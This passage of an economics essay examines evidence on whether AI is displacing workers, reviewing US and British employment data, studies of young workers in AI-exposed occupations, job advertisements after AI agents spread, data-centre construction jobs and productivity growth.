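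The automation of telephone exchanges provides some evidence on whether this happens. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without dial service in the 1940 census and found no clear fall in wages in the occupations that young women entered instead of becoming operators. Young women's share of the jobs in these occupations also stayed the same, so they did not push out other groups.

The test could not rule out a 10 per cent rise or fall in pay. The share of young women in restaurant work had risen by about a fifth. Even if total restaurant employment had grown that much, pay would have fallen by only 8 or 9 per cent with an η of 2, and the test could have missed a fall of that size.

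Job advertisements are better evidence that demand had grown. In a 2020 working paper, Feigenbaum and Gross counted newspaper issues with advertisements for typists and waitresses, and found about 20 per cent more after a city adopted dial telephones. Employers seem to have found other work for young women who would once have become operators, often in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

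But dial telephones removed only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in each city, and restaurants and offices could hire that many people. The 6.1 million highly exposed workers with the least adaptive capacity make up about 4 per cent of the whole workforce. If AI displaced even half of them within a few years, demand for workers in the occupations they could enter would have to grow unusually fast to keep pay there from falling.

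## What employment data show since 2022

AI has not displaced anything like that many people so far. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, up from about 3.6 per cent when OpenAI released ChatGPT four years earlier. But the rate would also stay low if every graduate who couldn't find office work took a job in a café. We also need to look at total employment, hiring for knowledge work exposed to AI, and jobs and output in physical work to see whether AI is saving labour and where that labour goes.

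### Total employment

PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the figures for September and October. A single weak month is poor evidence of a trend, though, because the smallest statistically significant monthly change in payrolls is about 122,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In the year before October, payrolls grew by an average of 48,000 a month, or about 0.4 per cent a year.

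People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, but there is no sign that large numbers have done so. The share of adults with a job was 59.3 per cent in November, the same as in October, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, which would discourage hiring with or without AI.

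The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether employment has changed more in the occupations where AI matters most. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 2026 analysis found no clear link. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change began before generative AI became widespread.

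Danish data allow a more direct test because they link workers' own reports of using AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI to answer questions and draft text, so they don't measure the effect of newer systems that carry out whole tasks.

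Few companies have announced layoffs because of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with 159 million payroll jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and may include cuts that companies would have made anyway.

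The monthly count of job cuts blamed on AI also varies too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The figures depend heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts and which reasons they give. Goldman, using a model that doesn't rely on announcements, estimated AI's net effect in June at a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

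### Young workers in exposed occupations

The evidence of change is stronger for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. Employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no widespread job loss.

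Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The 19 per cent is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people who are out of work. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The exposed group then employs 90 and the less exposed group 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, although all 200 have jobs. Successful reallocation could therefore produce a gap almost as large as the one in the data.

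It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by about 2 per cent while every older group grew. But ADP's sample has relatively few shops, hotels and restaurants, and some of the missing young workers may have found jobs there.

Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, and increased dismissals contributed little. The gap appears in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mainly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience, which new graduates have little of. Base pay has not diverged the way employment has.

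Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

The gap also shrinks when adjusted for the education each occupation requires, so young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks economic adviser says* describes research that dates the decline in graduates' advantage at finding work from about 2000. But if AI competes mainly with what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

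High interest rates are a less convincing alternative explanation. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

### Slower hiring without more layoffs

Unemployment can rise even if no firm dismisses more people. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

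s/(s + f)

If s is 1.5 per cent and f is 35 per cent, the unemployment rate is 4.1 per cent. If f falls to 30 per cent, unemployment rises to 4.8 per cent with no increase in layoffs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) applied this formula to American workers, grouped by how much of their occupation's work AI could do and how often employers in their industry advertised for AI skills. Workers who scored high on both measures still had lower unemployment than others, because they seldom lost their jobs. But their unemployment has risen more than other groups' since language models arrived. They now take longer to find jobs, while their rate of job loss has changed about as much as everyone else's.

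These workers also change employers less often than before, while their activities within the same job change more often. Both would happen if firms were giving existing staff different work instead of recruiting. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the weaker hiring has raised the country's underlying unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people, but stress that this is very uncertain. They also see recent signs that hiring of these workers has begun to recover.

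*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, similarly finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. This is because people are taking longer to find new jobs, while the rate at which they leave their old ones has not increased.

AI is probably not the main reason finding a job has become harder in the United States. The Richmond Fed found that between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for people with a strong attachment to work and by only 2 points for others, a difference it had not seen in earlier recessions. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that the decline was largest for strongly attached workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but there are too few of these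 workers to explain the national change. Workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the decline since mid-2023.

AI may not account for all of the other half, since employers who overhired office staff during the pandemic would also have cut back afterwards. In the Dallas Fed study *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. They concluded that AI had only slightly affected total unemployment.

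Experienced workers may still suffer more when they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most by these layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the ADP figures, since a 45-year-old analyst is less likely than a new graduate to be kept out of exposed work but has more to lose if it happens.

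### Job advertisements and AI agents

Until late 2025, most AI use consisted of questions and answers. AI agents carry out many steps on their own, such as searching a database, running code and editing files. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and its customers may not be typical, but a change this large suggests that we can learn little about agents from older studies.

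Borri and colleagues then estimated how exposed each firm was from how its share price moved in weeks when agent use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. Firms whose shares tended to do better in those weeks count as more exposed. The study covers 1,784 listed companies, which placed 34.8 million US job advertisements.

The main test uses Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, in September 2025. Before the release, job advertisements grew at about the same rate at more exposed firms as at other firms. Over the next six months, a firm with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7 per cent lower growth in job advertisements.

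| Type of advertisement | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| All | −4.7 per cent |
| Non-senior jobs | −4.5 per cent |
| Jobs requiring less than six years' experience | −4.9 per cent |
| Senior jobs | Not statistically significant |
| Jobs without a requirement to use AI tools | −5.2 per cent |
| Jobs with such a requirement | Little difference |

As in ADP's payroll records, the change affects junior jobs but not pay, measured here by advertised wages, which did not fall. This strengthens the ADP finding because the data are entirely different and cover a period after AI agents became widely used.

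However, job advertisements are an imperfect measure of employment, because firms sometimes recruit without advertising or advertise posts they never fill. The measure of exposure also reflects what investors believed as well as what firms did. Exposed firms were only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents in later reports to regulators. In another version of the test, the drop in advertisements was largest in health care, at 7.5 per cent. Much of that industry's work is physical, so the measure may reflect something besides agents.

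Borri and colleagues also found that standard scores of occupational AI exposure did little to predict changes in firms' job advertisements once they accounted for the firms' characteristics. Most of the other studies rely on scores of this kind, so the finding raises doubts about their results.

### Why graduate unemployment has not risen

If firms are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, we might expect more graduates to be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market, compared with earlier summers. They compared summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

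They also found none relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points but did not change the result. The only sign of a problem was some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

The studies differ in whom they count and in what they count.

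| Study | People or firms | Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, exposed occupations | Jobs | Same ages, less exposed occupations | 19 per cent shortfall |
| Ahn and Carollo | Workers with high AI exposure and adoption | Finding and losing jobs | Other workers | Slower finding, little extra loss |
| Kaymak | Exposed occupations | Unemployment | Less exposed occupations | Larger rise |
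| Borri and colleagues | Exposed listed firms | Advertisements | Less exposed firms | 4.7 per cent lower growth |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Earlier summers and two other groups | No significant rise |

Someone who hoped to become an analyst but works in a café counts toward the shortfall in the first row but does not count as unemployed in the last row. A graduate who stays at university for a master's degree doesn't appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures. The group they study also includes new nurses and teachers, whose prospects may have improved while those of programmers got worse.

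Comparing graduates with young people without degrees can hide AI's effect, because graduates who can't find office work may take jobs the other group would have had, leaving both worse off. Fairlie and Wu's baseline is the summers of 2022 to 2025, so if AI had been reducing hiring since 2023, the baseline would already include part of the effect.

Small samples make a moderate rise in unemployment hard to detect. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7 per cent are unemployed. The rate would have to change by more than two percentage points between two summers before researchers could be confident that the difference was not due to chance. The absence of a significant rise is good evidence against the collapse that some executives predicted, but a rise of one point could have gone unnoticed.

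### Jobs that firms never created

Most of these studies follow existing occupations or firms, so they can easily miss jobs that were never advertised or filled. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to count such jobs by comparing white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend would predict, because of slower hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

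The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, unlike the counted fall of 700,000, depends on the assumed growth trend. In a workforce of 50 million, assuming an annual growth rate half a percentage point lower would eliminate the 1.5 million missing jobs over six years. Growth could have slowed that much because the population was ageing or firms had already hired all the managers they needed. The report mentions AI as a possible cause but does not estimate how many of the missing jobs AI explains.

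The 4.4 million jobs elsewhere do not show that office workers moved into physical work either. New entrants to the labour market could have filled many of them, while former office workers retired or kept looking for work. Song and colleagues tracked individual moves between occupations, but their data end in 2024.

Professional and business services, which include consultancies, law firms and software companies, had added 269,000 jobs by October 2026 since a low point a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects hiring and layoffs to stay low for another year.

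### Physical work in the United States

The Bureau's preliminary October 2026 figures show which industries gained and lost jobs over the year. The November revisions lowered the total slightly.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-residential building and trades | 3.77 million | 3.90 million | +3.6 per cent |
| Residential building and trades | 3.29 million | 3.25 million | −1.2 per cent |
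| Health care | 18.22 million | 18.59 million | +2.1 per cent |
| Manufacturing | 12.60 million | 12.68 million | +0.6 per cent |
| Legal services | 1.23 million | 1.25 million | +1.9 per cent |
| Accounting and payroll services | 1.13 million | 1.13 million | No change |
| Computer systems design | 2.38 million | 2.35 million | −1.1 per cent |
| Insurance | 3.01 million | 2.92 million | −3.0 per cent |
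| Information | 2.85 million | 2.73 million | −4.2 per cent |
| All payroll jobs | 158.4 million | 159.3 million | +0.6 per cent |

Employment in physical work grew, mainly in health care, which accounts for more than two-fifths of all the new jobs. But employment in education and health grew even faster in rich countries long before AI, so the gain does not suggest an influx of displaced office workers. An ageing population could explain all the growth.

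The losses don't follow AI exposure closely either. Law firms and accountants do work that language models handle well, yet employment grew in one industry and held steady in the other. The information industry includes film studios and telephone companies, which were losing customers and jobs for other reasons. The table also counts all of an industry's workers together, so it wouldn't show whether an insurer had dismissed receptionists or analysts.

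Pay helps to show why an industry is growing, because an influx of displaced workers would hold wages down and stronger demand would raise them. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reports that construction employment grew by 1.3 per cent over the year and hourly wages by 4.3 per cent. Average hourly pay in the private sector rose by only 3.1 per cent in the year to October. The number of jobseekers with construction experience also fell sharply. This suggests that stronger demand is driving the growth in construction jobs, and there is little sign of an influx of office workers.

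### Jobs that AI investment has created

Much of that demand comes from AI itself, because companies need buildings for its computers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in the rest of construction, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June. Factories that supply the builders are also hiring. In November 2026, when total payrolls fell slightly, makers of metal products, computers and electronics added a combined 6,500 jobs.

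Lichtenberg points out that the 319,000 construction jobs and the 208,000 layoffs are not comparable, so they do not show that AI has created more work than it has destroyed. The first figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above a trend, and the second is a count of announced layoffs. Neither includes the graduates whom firms did not hire.

The data-centre construction jobs also differ from the reallocation in the 100-worker economy, where people moved into physical work because AI had made knowledge work more productive. Data centres need electricians whether or not the AI inside them ever saves any office work. Investors fund the construction because they expect future profits, and most of the demand for workers will end when the buildings are finished or the money runs out. The end of construction will not bring back the hours of office work that AI has saved.

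A new building job also does not always increase total physical output. If a contractor hires 100 electricians from housebuilding to wire a data centre, the country gets a data centre but fewer houses, and an analyst who lost a job that year is no closer to finding another. The US figures fit this pattern, since non-residential building gained about 135,000 jobs in a year while residential building lost about 40,000. High mortgage rates could also have caused the fall in housebuilding.

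Other kinds of construction are also weak. Obando (2026), in *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, quotes Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, as saying that other projects are "being held back". The association's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) finds that data centres, power plants and factories account for the demand. It also finds that only half of US metropolitan areas gained construction jobs, so a former office worker living elsewhere would have to move to get one of them.

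### Fewer physical jobs in Britain

In Britain, employment in the occupations least exposed to AI has fallen 2 to 4 per cent since 2021, according to Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, an article for the think tank British Progress that uses official survey data up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, highly exposed occupations grew 1.7 to 6.1 per cent faster than less exposed ones.

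AI may have had little to do with either change, because exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT. Within software, cybersecurity jobs have roughly tripled since early 2021, while the number of web designers has fallen. Total employment of programmers is below its 2023 peak but above its trend from 2004 to 2019.

In Britain, almost all the job losses in occupations less exposed to AI came in the building trades, machine operation, warehousing and delivery. Employment grew in care work, restaurants and coffee shops, so the decline was not general to physical work.

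Serôdio blames planning rules, expensive electricity and higher taxes. The evidence is strongest for construction, where output has fallen along with employment. Detailed planning approvals in England have dropped by about 37 per cent since 2019 and brick deliveries in Great Britain by about 30 per cent since 2018. Builders in London started 21,700 homes in 2022–23 and only 4,200 two years later. The article has much less evidence about warehouses and factories, where machines may also have replaced people.

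In the 100-worker economy, a fixed number of tools and sites limited the gain from reallocation. The limit is tighter in British housebuilding, where the number of sites with planning permission has fallen. If an analyst there retrained as a bricklayer, no extra house would be built until someone approved one. Serôdio argues for removing these barriers before large-scale displacement begins, because they already keep people from doing work that AI cannot do.

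### Productivity growth

If AI were saving much labour across the economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The latest US increase in output per hour, 2.1 per cent, is healthy but far below the tenfold gain in the imaginary office. Total hours worked have hardly grown, either because AI meant firms needed few extra workers or because few were available. With unemployment at 4.0 per cent, the second explanation is at least as plausible as the first.

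AI could raise productivity inside firms without the gains standing out in these figures. Serôdio cites a study of about 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent, without job cuts. In the US, about a quarter of business establishments use AI, and large ones use it more than small ones. If firms that employ half the workforce adopted it over three years and each gained 4 per cent, national productivity would be 2 per cent higher. That would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is often less than its ordinary ups and downs.

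Faster growth would not prove that AI had saved labour either, because building data centres raises output directly, as any investment boom does. AI hardware investment in the US now exceeds its 2022 level by $697 billion a year, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like a spending boom than a productivity revolution.

Better evidence would require tracking individuals, as research on the telephone operators did. None of the AI studies has yet tracked people who left exposed office jobs, or who failed to get them, to see how many went to work in hospitals or on building sites and what they earned there.
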